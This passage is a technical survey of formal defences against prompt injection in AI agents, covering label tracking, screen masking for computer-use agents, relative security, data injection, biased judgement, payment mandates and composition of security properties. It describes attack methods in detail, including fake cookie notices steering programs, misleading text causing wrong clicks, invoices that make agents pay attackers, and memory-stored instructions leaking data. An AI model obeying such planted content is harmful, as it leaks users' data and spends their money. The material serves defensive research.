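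where $\lambda(x_i)$ is the label of each value and $pc$ is the label of the decisions that led to the step. If a tool's policy does not allow that label, SPA rejects the whole plan. The planner can't revise it, because repeated attempts would give attackers a way to influence later plans. On Tuesday, SPA would therefore reject the order if its policy required a trusted product number. It would also reject an order for a product that the user had named if the plan made the purchase depend on the seller's warranty terms.

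Girrens and Wang tested SPA with the model GPT-5.4-nano on AgentDojo and on AgentDojo-MQ, their version that splits each task into two to five linked requests. The planner knew which tools were available in these tests:

| Test | Label checks | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| AgentDojo | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo-MQ | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
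| AgentDojo-MQ | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

The last 0.2% appears to be two runs that the benchmark counted as successful attacks even though SPA had rejected the plan. Later plans could usually reuse stored values even though the planner couldn't see them. With the checks on, they retrieved a result from the right earlier request in 89.9% of the cases where one existed.

Writing the plan first had already stopped nearly all the attacks, so we can learn little from these tests about what the labels add. Their effect on usefulness is much clearer, since the checks reduced the number of completed tasks by more than two-fifths in both versions. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their attack is a weak test of memory, because it mainly targets what tools return during the current request. Even when they showed the stored values directly to later planners, with the checks off, the attack success rate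 rose only from 0.3% to 0.6%. An attack designed to stay in memory and act during a later request might do much better against an agent that doesn't retain its labels.

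## What can be guaranteed when trusted and untrusted content share a screen?

When an agent works through tools, each tool returns its result separately, so the system can label the result before the model reads it. Many agents instead use a computer as a person does, by looking at screenshots and sending clicks and keystrokes. A screenshot of the drill's page is a single image that may contain the marketplace's "Buy" button, the seller's photo, customers' reviews and an advertisement, and nothing in the pixels shows who supplied each part.

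Actions are ambiguous too. A click might put the drill in the basket, delete an account or open an advertiser's site, depending on what is under the pointer. This makes it harder for an operator to write a policy for clicks than for a tool that only sends email.

### Generation integrity and grounding integrity

*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) divides each step of a computer-use agent into action generation, where the agent decides what to do next, and visual grounding, where it works out which clicks and keystrokes will do it. Suppose a shop manager asks an agent to copy a customer's review into a product's Description field. An instruction in the review could persuade the agent to overwrite the product's title instead. Even if the agent chooses the right field, a misleading advertisement could make it click on the wrong one.

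Secure-CUA has a requirement for each stage. Generation integrity means that untrusted content affects the agent's choice of action only in ways fixed beforehand:

$$\mathrm{Generate}\big(U, H_t, (o_t^T, o_t^U)\big) = f_t^{\mathrm{act}}\big(o_t^T,\ f_t^{\mathrm{end}}(o_t^U)\big)$$

The left side of the equation is the action the agent chooses at step $t$, given the user's instruction $U$, the history $H_t$, and the trusted and untrusted parts of the screen, $o_t^T$ and $o_t^U$. On the right side, $f_t^{\mathrm{end}}$ extracts certain values from the untrusted part, and $f_t^{\mathrm{act}}$ builds the action from those values and the trusted part. The equation must hold whatever the untrusted part contains.

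The agent must choose both functions using only trusted information, before it obtains any of the values. Otherwise, an attacker who could influence the choice of functions could make the equation true of any action. Choudhary and colleagues call this bounded endorsement because it limits both what untrusted information the agent may use and how. In the example, the review may supply the text to type but may not choose the field it goes in.

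Grounding integrity means that clicks and keystrokes carry out the chosen operation on the intended object, whatever the untrusted part of the screen shows. Any permitted influence from untrusted content is already reflected in the chosen action, so the grounding stage does not need that content as input.

### Copying the review

Secure-CUA meets the two requirements by giving the stages to separate models and hiding untrusted content from both. It copies the review as follows:

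1. **Mask.** A browser extension covers the review, the advertisement and any other untrusted region with numbered placeholders.
2. **Commit.** A planning model sees the masked screen and writes a short program for the next action only. The program asks for the exact text of region 7 and types it into the Description field.
3. **Query.** A separate model sees region 7 with unrelated content blacked out. It receives the program's question and the type of answer required, but not the user's task.
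4. **Build the action.** An interpreter runs the program and produces one action, "type this text into the Description field". The text stays sealed, and the action contains only a reference to it.
5. **Locate the target.** A grounding model finds the Description field on the masked screen. The software running the agent checks that the field accepts text and that the page hasn't changed, and then inserts the review.

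The planning model then receives a new masked screenshot, with the filled field also hidden, and writes the next program. If the review contains an instruction, that instruction ends up in the Description field as ordinary text. A program can also choose between actions based on a query's answer, but it can't use retrieved text to name a button or field.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

Choudhary and colleagues prove that an agent satisfies both requirements throughout any finite run if its two stages are secure and a trusted runtime handles every command. At each step of the proof, if the run has been sound so far, the first requirement makes the next action legitimate, the second ensures that the commands reach that action's target, and the runtime executes nothing else. Both requirements hold for every possible untrusted screen, so the theorem covers all the reviews, photos and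 advertisements together, even if the attacker rewrites them in response to what the agent does.

They also prove a kind of converse. If a flaw in either stage lets an attacker efficiently control the outcome of any step, the attacker can efficiently bring about any sequence of steps the application allows, so securing only one stage is not enough.

The guarantee for Secure-CUA depends on several assumptions:

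- The division of the screen is correct, so that everything an attacker can control counts as untrusted.
- The user's instruction, the application and the underlying software are trustworthy.
- The interpreter and the runtime work correctly, and the agent can act only through them.
- The grounding model finds the right target when it sees the masked screen.

The first assumption matters most, because the proof starts from a correctly divided screen and doesn't show how to divide it. The last assumption can fail even without an attacker. The runtime checks that the chosen field accepts text, but the Title field also accepts text, so a grounding model can confuse it with the intended field and still pass the check.

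The third assumption also limits where the guarantee applies. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) points out that Secure-CUA protects how an agent selects actions on the screen. An agent that can also run scripts or call a website's programming interface may produce the same effect in a way that Secure-CUA doesn't control.

Some information about untrusted content still reaches the planning model. Each placeholder shows the approximate length of the text behind it, and the attacker can choose that length. The history shows which button the last program pressed, which may have depended on a query's answer. The requirements apply to each step given the history so far, so the theorem does not limit the total information these signals can carry over a long run.

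### What the protection costs

Choudhary and colleagues tested Secure-CUA on 400 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted websites. They took 100 tasks each from a forum, an online shop, the shop's administration pages and the code-hosting site GitLab. They ran every task with five random seeds on each of three models (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash), for 6,000 runs. They compared Secure-CUA with an unprotected agent and with CaMeL-CUA, an earlier protected design.

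| Agent | Tasks completed | Tokens per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 55.12% | 375,000 | 141 seconds |
| CaMeL-CUA | 13.17% | 182,000 | 408 seconds |
| Secure-CUA | 53.55% | 414,000 | 426 seconds |

On average, Secure-CUA lowered the success rate by less than two percentage points, used 10% more tokens and took three times as long as the unprotected agent. The effect on success varied widely between models. With Gemini, Secure-CUA completed more tasks than the unprotected agent on all four sites, by 20.4 points on the shop's administration pages, but with Claude Opus 5 its success rate was as much as 13.4 points lower on a single site. Choudhary and colleagues suggest that dividing the work between models may help on crowded pages.

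The comparison with CaMeL-CUA is less even than it looks in the table, because CaMeL-CUA used the older GPT-5 as its planner in every configuration, while Secure-CUA used the newer models.

These runs show that an agent can still do much of its work with the masks in place. They do not measure its security, because none of them included an attacker. The claim that the agent is secure depends on the design argument and its assumptions.

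### CaMeL-CUA: a fixed plan that still has to find the buttons

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* presents CaMeL-CUA, which extends CaMeL's method of planning before reading to agents that use screens. Its planner never sees the screen, so it writes the whole program in advance, with branches for every situation it can foresee. These programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Roughly half of each program consisted of fallbacks that a given run never used. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection, CaMeL-CUA completed 28% with one plan and 57% with up to five.

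An attacker cannot add a step to such a program. But a quarantined model still reads the unmasked screen to report what is there and where to click, which leaves the attacker two ways to influence the agent.

The first is branch steering, in which false information sends the program down a branch that the planner wrote for another situation. In one demonstration, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the program's routine for closing such notices clicked it. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code caught this trick in static banners but not in banners built with HTML5. A second model had trouble distinguishing fake notices from real ones without disrupting legitimate tasks.

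The second route is grounding. Choudhary and colleagues asked CaMeL-CUA to upvote a particular forum post and placed misleading text elsewhere on the page. In four of five runs, the quarantined model returned the position of another post's downvote button, and the program clicked it. The program followed the intended branch and ran the intended statement, so a check of the program alone would have found nothing wrong. This was a single task, so the result shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work.

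Tests with ready-made attacks can miss this weakness. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) reports no successful attacks on CaMeL-CUA in 185 attack tasks, run with two planning models. Some of the attacks may have failed because the agent did so little. On one set of 65 tasks, CaMeL-CUA completed only 18.5% with the weaker planner, while the unprotected agent completed 95.4%.

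### Masking without a committed program

In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) protect the grounding stage as Secure-CUA does, by hiding untrusted regions from the model that chooses where to click. Their system, UCM, lets the agent query a quarantined model about a hidden region. The answer must be yes or no, a number, a date or an item from a short list, and text reaches the agent only if the user approves it. None of the attacks they planted in GitLab pages succeeded against UCM, while 17% succeeded against an unprotected agent.

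UCM's answers go back to the agent, which decides what to do with them. No program fixes their use in advance, so UCM does not enforce generation integrity. For example, a user might ask the agent to invite a colleague to the project "dotfiles". The project names are hidden, so the agent asks about each one in turn and acts on the first "yes". An attacker who causes a false "yes" for another project can make the agent invite the colleague to that project instead.

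A Secure-CUA program that asked the same questions would make the same mistake, because its author would have let the answers decide which project to open. Secure-CUA's advantage is that the answers can affect only that choice, while in UCM they may also affect anything the agent does later. Secure-CUA can also copy hidden text without user approval, which matters because 47.6% of its queries were for text.

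*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an attacker could gain through UCM's answers. It assumed the worst case, in which the attacker dictates the output of any model that reads untrusted content. With every element correctly labeled, 4.6% to 6.8% of attacks still succeeded against UCM, depending on the model. The paper's own system, also called SPIDES, stopped all of them. The system lets the agent reveal a hidden value but then treats everything the agent has read as untrusted and asks the user before any consequential action. It reads a text outline of the page instead of a screenshot, which avoids part of the difficulty of separating trusted from untrusted content on a shared screen.

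### Who supplies the labels?

Both Secure-CUA and UCM need someone to decide which parts of a page to hide. Choudhary and colleagues wrote their rules by hand, with 18 entries for the forum, 24 for the shop, 66 for GitLab and 123 for the shop's administration pages. The rules have to reflect who writes what on each site. Nikolić and colleagues give official product descriptions as an example of trusted content, whereas Secure-CUA's rules for the shop hide product names, photos and descriptions. Either choice could be right for a shop that writes its own descriptions. On the drill marketplace, trusting descriptions would show the seller's text directly to the planning model.

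Zverev and colleagues argue that only a site's operator knows where each element comes from. They propose that operators add two HTML attributes, one stating whether an element is trusted and the other stating who may read it. The user keeps a list of sites whose operators they trust, and SPIDES treats content on all other sites as untrusted. Chrome for Developers (2026) already asks developers who offer tools to browser agents to flag any tool that returns user-generated or external content, but this flag covers a tool's whole output, not parts of a page.

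Site operators may have no reason to label their content honestly. In minutes published by W3C (2025), the web standards body, a participant objected that publishers who don't want automated visitors would want to mark all their articles as untrusted and all their advertisements as trusted.

A language model could write the rules instead. Nikolić and colleagues removed all text from a page's code so that an injection could not influence the labelling, then asked a model to identify the untrusted parts from the remaining structure. The model missed no groups of untrusted elements on Reddit, but misses made up 5.8% of its results on Booking.com and 8.5% on GitLab.

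Seip and colleagues reversed the default. Their system, SA-CUA, starts with all page content masked and reveals only what its rules identify as trusted. They compared it with UCM's automatic labelling on 115 hand-labelled web screens, using two models to write the rules:

| Labelling method | Model writing the rules | Untrusted free text left visible | Trusted content hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCM | Qwen3.8-27B | 44.1% | 5.2% |
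| UCM | GPT-5.6-Luna | 36.7% | 4.7% |
| SA-CUA | Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 76.9% |
| SA-CUA | GPT-5.6-Luna | 0% | 56.3% |

UCM did much worse here than in its original test, partly because Seip and colleagues classed more content as untrusted. They treated an element as untrusted if anyone but the site's operator could change what it displays. They also counted individual elements instead of groups. SA-CUA had no leaks on any of the 160 screens they labelled, which included desktop applications. Even if those screens were independent samples, leaks could still occur on up to 1.9% of screens, at 95% confidence.

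Hiding so much trusted content makes an agent less useful. On 36 ordinary desktop tasks, SA-CUA completed 30.6% with Qwen and 38.9% with GPT-5.6-Luna, while the unprotected agent completed 58.3% with either model. Some of these failures occurred instead because SA-CUA refuses to act on untrusted information it cannot check against an independent source.

*Prismata* (Villa, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to limit the damage from labelling errors. The system decides whether the agent may use a button by examining only the button and the elements that enclose it, so an injection elsewhere on the page cannot affect the decision. The researchers used language models to identify 90,408 pieces of untrusted content on 5,664 web pages. Only 1,086 enclosed something that an agent could click or fill in, and all but 94 of these had an earlier warning cue, such as a "Reviews"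 heading. All but 15 of the 94 were ordinary links. But attackers choose where to write, so the rarity of such places protects users less than it would if injections appeared at random.

Prismata also leaves untrusted text visible when the task requires it and only stops the agent from interacting with that text. Untrusted text, such as a review, can therefore still influence which of the permitted buttons the agent presses. In tests with three kinds of malicious pop-up, Prismata cut the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. Without an attack, it reduced the share of tasks completed from 29.9% to 26.6%.

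### When a label is wrong

If a label wrongly marks trusted content as untrusted, the agent may be unable to read a menu or find a button, and the task may fail. If a label wrongly marks untrusted content as trusted, the planning model can read the attacker's text, and Secure-CUA's theorem no longer applies.

The default setting determines whether an oversight exposes untrusted content to the agent or hides trusted content from it. On a trusted site, SPIDES treats unlabelled elements as trusted unless an enclosing element has a different label, so the agent would see a new comment box that the operator forgot to label. UCM's rules list what to hide, so the agent would also see anything the operator forgot to list. In SA-CUA, content stays masked if its rule is missing.

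Nikolić and colleagues tested the effect of one wrong label by marking GitLab's issue descriptions, which contained the attacks, as trusted. The agent's safety then depended on how well its model, Claude Sonnet 4, resisted the text it read. The attack success rate rose from zero to 6%, compared with 8% for an agent protected only by a warning in its instructions and 17% for one with no defence. The margins of error are about as large as the differences between these rates. The agent with the wrong label still had a warning about malicious web content in its instructions, and the researchers suggest this may explain why its rate stayed low.

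## What can an attacker still do while the guarantee holds?

Correct labels and masks stop the drill seller from choosing the agent's actions, but the listing can still be false. Strict noninterference would stop the listing from affecting the purchase, so the agent would have to make the same decision whether the drill cost $90 or $900. But the user wants prices, reviews and warranty terms to affect the choice, and strangers write all of them.

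Untrusted content therefore has some permitted influence on every useful agent, meaning the effects that the task requires. To limit this influence, an operator must separate these effects from the ones an attacker adds. The operator could write a policy for each task that lists what the agent may reveal or rely on, but every new task from a user would need a new policy. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) instead uses the task itself as the policy.

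### Relative security

Dongol's main example is an assistant that sends the user's calendar to anyone who emails a meeting request. The assistant violates noninterference, because what outsiders receive depends on private data, but the user wanted it to share that data. Noninterference is therefore too strict here, and so is counting every obeyed injection as a failure. If an attacker's email tells the assistant to send the calendar and the assistant obeys, the attacker gets only what an ordinary meeting request would have gotten them.

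Relative security compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent. Both follow the same plan, which a trusted planner writes before either agent reads any untrusted content, and both run under the same monitor, a program that allows or refuses each tool call and each read. The reference agent differs only in that its model never follows instructions in untrusted content, although it still uses that content as data.

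Let $O(s,a)$ be the messages the attacker sees from the real agent when the user's private data is $s$ and the attacker's content is $a$. Let $R(s,a)$ be the same for the reference agent. In simplified form, the real agent is relatively secure if, for any $s_1$, $s_2$ and $a$,

$$O(s_1,a) \ne O(s_2,a) \;\Longrightarrow\; R(s_1,a') \ne R(s_2,a') \text{ for some } a'$$

If an injection lets the attacker tell two possible secrets apart, some input $a'$, which can differ from the injection, must let the attacker tell the same two apart through the reference agent. The calendar assistant passes because a genuine meeting request can serve as $a'$. If the assistant also holds a password-reset code and an injection makes it send the code, it fails, because no email would make the reference agent do that.

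The definition limits which secrets an attacker can tell apart, but not how quickly. Suppose a task lets outsiders guess a four-digit PIN and learn whether they are right. An injection that makes the agent send the whole PIN would still satisfy the definition, because an outsider could already tell any two PINs apart by guessing one of them. The attacker would learn in one message what could otherwise take 9,999 guesses. Dongol gives a stricter version that excludes such cases by requiring $a'$ to depend only on $a$, not on the secrets.

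Taking away a permission can also make an agent fail. If the plan itself sends a secret to the attacker and an injection sends it by another route, the agent passes because the reference agent leaks the secret too. Revoking the planned route stops the reference agent from leaking it, so the real agent fails even though it leaks no more than before. Adding a tool can also make an agent fail, since it may pass with only an inbox and with only web access but fail with both.

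### The fence theorem

Suppose an agent looks up the user's account number, reads an email and summarises it. The plan doesn't include opening a web page, but the agent has a tool for doing so, and an injection in the email could make the agent use it to send the account number to the attacker. A fence is a monitor rule that withdraws such tools once the agent reads untrusted content. Here it stops the leak, and the user still gets the summary.

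Dongol's fence theorem covers every plan. If the monitor responds to the first untrusted read by permanently revoking every tool an injection can call, the agent is relatively secure. The model can't obey content it hasn't read, and after the first read the monitor refuses every injected call. A refused call has no effect that the attacker can see, so the attacker sees the same messages the reference agent would have sent. As with labels, extra untrusted channels don't help the attacker.

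The theorem has several conditions:

- **Single calls.** Each injection causes one tool call. An injection that could run a longer program might copy a secret into a variable that the plan later sends.
- **A fixed schedule.** The model doesn't decide when to obey by looking at private data or at the monitor's responses.
- **Limited observation.** The attacker sees the contents and order of messages, but not their timing or the monitor's refusals. The test also doesn't count a difference in the number of messages as a leak.
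- **A complete monitor.** Every call and every untrusted read goes through the monitor, and the attacker can't write to sources that the plan trusts.
- **An end to obeying.** If the agent runs indefinitely, the model can't go on obeying injections forever without returning to the plan.

An agent that gives up its tools too late is still open to attack. If it reads the email, then the account number, and only then gives up its tools, an injection in the email can make it misuse them before that point. Giving up the tools after the email but before the account number still exposes any private data already in memory.

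An assistant that handles a series of emails needs its tools restored for each one. The monitor can safely restore them only when the language model starts a fresh session that retains nothing from earlier untrusted content. Dongol models a reported attack on ChatGPT in which an instruction stored in long-term memory returned in later conversations and leaked the user's messages. The fence failed in this formal model because loading the memory did not count as an untrusted read. The theorem applied again once loading the memory was counted as one.

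Dongol used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to check the theorem and the verdicts on 25 small example agents. The verdicts concern only security. A monitor that refuses everything passes the test, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and loses the same tools. In the drill purchase, an injection could call the ordering tool, so a fence would have to cover that tool and would block the order, just as the strict label rule does.

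### Limits on calls, and agents without a plan

A monitor can limit how often the agent uses a tool instead of withdrawing it, but this doesn't control which calls the agent makes. Suppose the assistant may send one message per run. If the plan has the agent send the calendar before it reads any email, the agent has used its allowance by the time an injection arrives and is relatively secure against injected messages. If the agent reads the email first, an injection can make it use its one message to send the reset code, and the monitor then blocks the planned reply.

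User approval has the same weakness if it covers a tool rather than a particular call, because an attacker can then use an injection to send their own message under that approval. If the user approves the exact message, only that message can go out. Even then, an attacker who can time the messages may learn whether the approved text happens to match some private data.

The framework needs a plan that exists before the agent reads anything untrusted. Agents whose model chooses each call as it goes, like the ordinary loop in Codex, have no such plan, so the framework has no reference agent to compare them with. Dongol also leaves out teams of agents, as well as tools whose reply depends on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs. The shopping agent's price lookup would be such a tool if the seller ran it. Relative security concerns only leaks, so an attacker can still make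 the agent act without violating it, as long as the action reveals nothing.

### Paying the attacker and then the bill

Dongol's follow-up, *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026), extends the comparison to actions. In one case, taken from AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user asks the agent to pay a bill that also contains an instruction to transfer money to the attacker. The agent pays the attacker and then the bill. The attacker has learned nothing about the user's data, so the agent is relatively secure, but the user has lost money.

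Relative integrity rules this out. It compares the sequence of trusted inputs and effects in each run, where effects are tool calls that the monitor allowed. If something other than the trusted inputs, normally the attacker's content, can change that sequence, the reference agent must be able to produce the same sequence from the same trusted inputs and some untrusted content. In the banking case, the plan has one payment command and never repeats it, so the reference agent pays at most once whatever the bill contains. The real agent paid twice, so it violates relative integrity.

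Dongol illustrates the definition with a task to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. The agent obeys whatever the invoice asks:

| Content of the invoice | What the agent does | Relative integrity |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary bill | Pays Bob | Accepted |
| A request to change the payee | Pays the attacker instead of Bob | Accepted |
| A request for an extra payment | Pays both | Rejected |
| A request to delete the email afterwards | Pays Bob and deletes the email | Rejected |

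The second verdict is correct even though the attacker gets the money, because an invoice that named the attacker as payee would have had the same result with the reference agent. Obeying the instruction therefore gave the attacker nothing new. The weakness is in the plan, which pays whomever the invoice names. Dongol recommends adding a rule to the plan, such as paying only the user's contacts, and checking it on the reference agent. If the real agent has relative integrity, the rule then also holds in every run that the attacker can affect.

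The fence theorem extends to relative integrity, so a fence would stop the double payment, but it would also block the honest bill. A list of approved payees does less harm because the agent can still pay its bills. The attacker can't add an outside account, but an injection can still make the agent pay a listed company twice.

An agent can have relative integrity without relative security, or the reverse. In the EchoLeak attack, an email caused Microsoft 365 Copilot to include an image in its answer, and the request for that image leaked the user's data. An honest email could have led to the same request, so Dongol's model of the attack has relative integrity but not relative security.

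Passing both tests may not be enough. Suppose a support agent releases order details if its model judges that the customer has given the right credential. An email that gets the model to accept anyone passes both tests, because the reference agent already lets outsiders test guesses and would send the same reply to a customer with the right credential. But this one email works for every customer, which no email could do with the reference agent. Dongol therefore defines a stronger property, relative robustness, which requires the same reference runs to reproduce both the leak and the effects.

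In recordings from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players guard accounts with prompts, the same short input got past 43 of the 77 players' defences on which Dongol could compare it with a right and a wrong password. Checking the password in ordinary code, instead of having the model do it, fixes this.

### False data that contains no instruction

Dongol's attackers mostly succeed by getting the model to obey them. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) had already described data injection, in which false information with no explicit instruction ends up in a tool call or in the agent's answer. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies a more damaging form, in which the agent mistakes the attacker's data for trusted data, such as the name of a message's author or the identity of a button.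 The agent continues with the user's task but acts on false facts.

Choi and colleagues found that three browser agents, including Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, were vulnerable. An agent asked to summarise product reviews could end up making a purchase the user hadn't requested. An attacker could also get three coding agents to run a command by making it appear that a project's maintainer had recommended it. Asking the user to confirm each action gave little protection, because the agent's explanation relied on the same false information. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the reports.

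To compare defences, Choi and colleagues added 108 of these attacks to AgentDojo and ran them on agents using GPT-5.2. The benchmark's usual attacks, which contain instructions, succeeded at most 0.7% of the time with any of the defences, and 0.2% of the time with none added. The new attacks did much better:

| Defence | Success rate of data injection |
|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% |
| Classifier that screens inputs | 50.0% |
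| Second model that checks actions against the task | 45.4% |
| Plan written in advance (IsolateGPT) | 40.7% |
| Random codes attached to field names | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | 25.0% |
| Rules on tool calls (Progent) | 22.2% |
| CaMeL in strict mode | 0.0% |

The classifier flagged none of the 108 attacks without instructions, though it flagged about a third of those with them. Writing a plan in advance protects the sequence of steps, but an attacker can still supply a false value for a step to use. CaMeL's strict mode stopped every attack by tracking both data and decisions, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 86.5% to 36.5%. Its normal mode let through 23.1% of the attacks, partly because a bug removed labels from values that the quarantined model had extracted.

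With Agent Data Injection, a drill seller might make a false price comparison look like the output of the price-lookup service. Reliable tracking of where data came from can expose that forgery. But the seller can also simply write "two-year warranty" in the product description. The agent knows that the claim comes from the seller and believes it, and tracking its source doesn't show whether it is true.

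### Biased judgement

A seller can influence the agent without making a false claim or hiding an instruction, for instance by using flattering language. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls this judgement manipulation. Its examples include a research paper that praises itself to an AI reviewer and product reviews written to mislead a shopping agent.

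The property that would prevent it is judgement integrity. Let $J(q,d)$ be the agent's decision on the user's request $q$ after reading the data $d$, and let $\delta$ be material that an attacker adds to $d$. For every task-irrelevant $\delta$,

$$J(q, d \oplus \delta) = J(q, d)$$

Here $\oplus$ means adding the material to the data. The material is task-irrelevant if adding it wouldn't change a correct reasoner's answer. For example, praise doesn't improve a paper's results, so it should not change the review.

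This definition is hard to apply to a lie about the warranty. If the correct reasoner knows the drill's real terms, the false claim is irrelevant and the agent should ignore it, but the agent cannot do so without another source. If the reasoner has only the listing, the claim is relevant, and the agent can believe it without violating judgement integrity.

None of the 11 defences that Qu and colleagues assess provably enforces judgement integrity. They credit CaMeL with full protection against injected instructions and forbidden data flows, but with none against biased judgement. No system can judge a listing without using the listing itself as evidence.

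The size of the effect can be measured in money. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, showed language models pairs of otherwise matched headphones or coffee machines and added a sentence of marketing to one of them. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Six kinds of sentence each led the models to choose the marketed product at least 95% of the time at equal prices, but their value ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price. On a $90 drill, that would be between about $1.40 and $19.

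Not all of this is bias, because a true claim that thousands of customers bought a product is information that a buyer might reasonably give some weight. Other sentences only restated a fact, such as by giving the share of buyers who keep a product instead of the share who return it. That restatement had one of the largest effects and comes close to a direct violation of judgement integrity. Buecheler and colleagues ran 113,472 trials, mostly on older models, including GPT-4o, and the results varied between models, so the percentages may not apply to current shopping agents.

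### Capping what a dishonest seller can gain

Suppose the agent's plan is to read the listing, check whether it meets the user's conditions, and place one order if it does. The seller falsely promises a two-year warranty, and the agent buys the drill. The reference agent would have bought it too, so the purchase violates neither relative security nor relative integrity. The seller doesn't need an injection, because telling the agent to ignore a missing warranty would achieve no more than lying about it.

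The operator can still limit the loss with rules that don't depend on whether the agent believes the seller. If an order can cost at most $p$ and the agent may place at most $n$ orders, the user can lose at most $np$. Each rule alone leaves a gap:

| Limit | What it prevents | What the seller can still do |
|---|---|---|
| At most $120 per order | A single large charge | Sell several unsuitable drills |
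| Payment only through the marketplace | A transfer to an outside account | Collect the money as an ordinary seller |
| One order | Repeated purchases | Sell one unsuitable drill at any price |
| All three | A loss of more than $120 | Sell one unsuitable drill for up to $120 |

As with the assistant's single message, a limit of one order doesn't ensure that the agent buys the right drill. If the agent orders a bad drill first, it can't order a better one without asking the user. The user's $120 cap also leaves room for the seller to overcharge. If persuasive wording were worth 21.4% of the price, the seller could ask $109 for a drill that matches a rival's at $90 and still make the sale half the time.

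Payment systems already support such limits. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), signed documents called mandates state what an agent may pay. According to *ActWithin* (2026), a payment mandate fixes the recipient and the amount, and AP2 also allows a total budget and a maximum number of payments.

The limits help only if the seller can't set them. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, describes a merchant who quotes a price range of $50 to $80 for a camera and names no recipient. An AI component that has become too lenient accepts the quote as the user's limit, so the mandate doesn't restrict who receives the money, and the merchant then charges the full $80. *Beyond the Mandate* recommends that a fixed policy outside the model decide when to consult the user, and that the user see the exact maximum before signing, with a warning if the mandate doesn't restrict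 the recipient.

Signing a mandate doesn't correct a false listing. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) notes that mandates are strong evidence of what someone signed but don't show that the order matched the user's request. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), another study of AP2, finds no guarantee that the information behind a mandate is trustworthy. Even a user who approves the exact drill, seller and price may be relying on the same false warranty claim as the agent.

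These caps apply to each user separately. If 1,000 people send agents with the same limits to the same listing, the seller could still take up to $120,000 in total without exceeding any user's cap.

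## When do guarantees for the parts become a guarantee for the whole?

Spending caps work whatever happens inside the agent, because they apply at the moment of payment. Most other protections cover a single component. Researchers studying ordinary software in the 1980s and 1990s found that a system can be insecure even when every component has been proved secure. An operator who assembles an agent from different suppliers' models, filters and tools therefore can't conclude that it is secure just because each part comes with evidence of its own security.

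### Two secure components, one insecure system

*Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) showed that connecting two systems that each satisfy a noninterference-type definition can produce a system that violates it. Most of this early work is about secrets, but the results also apply to an attacker's influence if we replace "secret" with "untrusted" and "public" with "trusted".

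A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose component $A$ of a shopping agent reads one bit, $x$, from the drill seller's page. $A$ also picks a random bit $z$ and sends it to component $B$, while $B$ picks a random bit $y$ and sends it to $A$. All three bits count as untrusted. Each component then produces one trusted bit:

$$t_A = x \oplus y \oplus z, \qquad t_B = y \oplus z$$

Here $\oplus$ gives 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. $A$ is secure on its own because $z$ is random, so $t_A$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever $x$ and $y$ are. $B$ is also secure on its own, because $y$ is random. But when the two are connected, the random bits cancel out, and $t_A$ and $t_B$ differ exactly when $x$ is 1. If the agent orders the drill whenever the two trusted bits differ, the seller decides whether the agent buys it.

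The argument for $A$ works only if nothing else uses $z$ in a trusted output. But $B$ also uses it that way, and the definition of a secure component allows this.

The example depends on randomness. If the components are deterministic, run in a fixed order, and produce trusted outputs that depend only on their trusted inputs, connecting them is harmless, because each trusted message depends only on earlier trusted messages. But language models sample their words at random, so an agent's designer can't rely on this case.

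### Which connections preserve security

McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, sorted the results by how the components are connected. Security properties generally survive when components run side by side without exchanging messages, or when one component feeds another and gets nothing back. Many can fail when there is feedback, meaning that messages go both ways. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference is preserved when components are connected without feedback, and gave a method of connecting components that preserves it with feedback.

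The example fits this pattern. If $B$ does not share $y$, $A$'s output becomes $x \oplus z$. Whether the two trusted bits differ then depends on $x \oplus y$, and because $y$ is random, the seller no longer has influence.

Some stricter properties survive feedback too. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) shows that connecting systems with a property called restrictiveness produces a whole that is also restrictive. McLean's alternative, separability, is simpler. In terms of trust, it requires every possible trusted behaviour to be compatible with every possible untrusted behaviour, including the untrusted messages the component sends. $A$ is not separable because its trusted bit is tied to the $z$ it sends to $B$.

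Shi, McDermid and Moffett (1993) point out in *Applying noninterference to composition of systems* that properties this strict may demand too much of individual components. They account for the connections between components with rely and guarantee conditions, which state what a component needs from its surroundings and what it provides in return. $A$'s rely condition would be that no other component uses $z$ in a trusted output, and a designer would see at once that $B$ doesn't guarantee this.

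Security can also come from how components are connected. Mantel (2002), in *On the Composition of Secure Systems*, notes that a system satisfies most of these properties if nothing connects its secret and public components, even if nobody has proved anything about the components. Mantel also finds less obvious arrangements with a similar effect.

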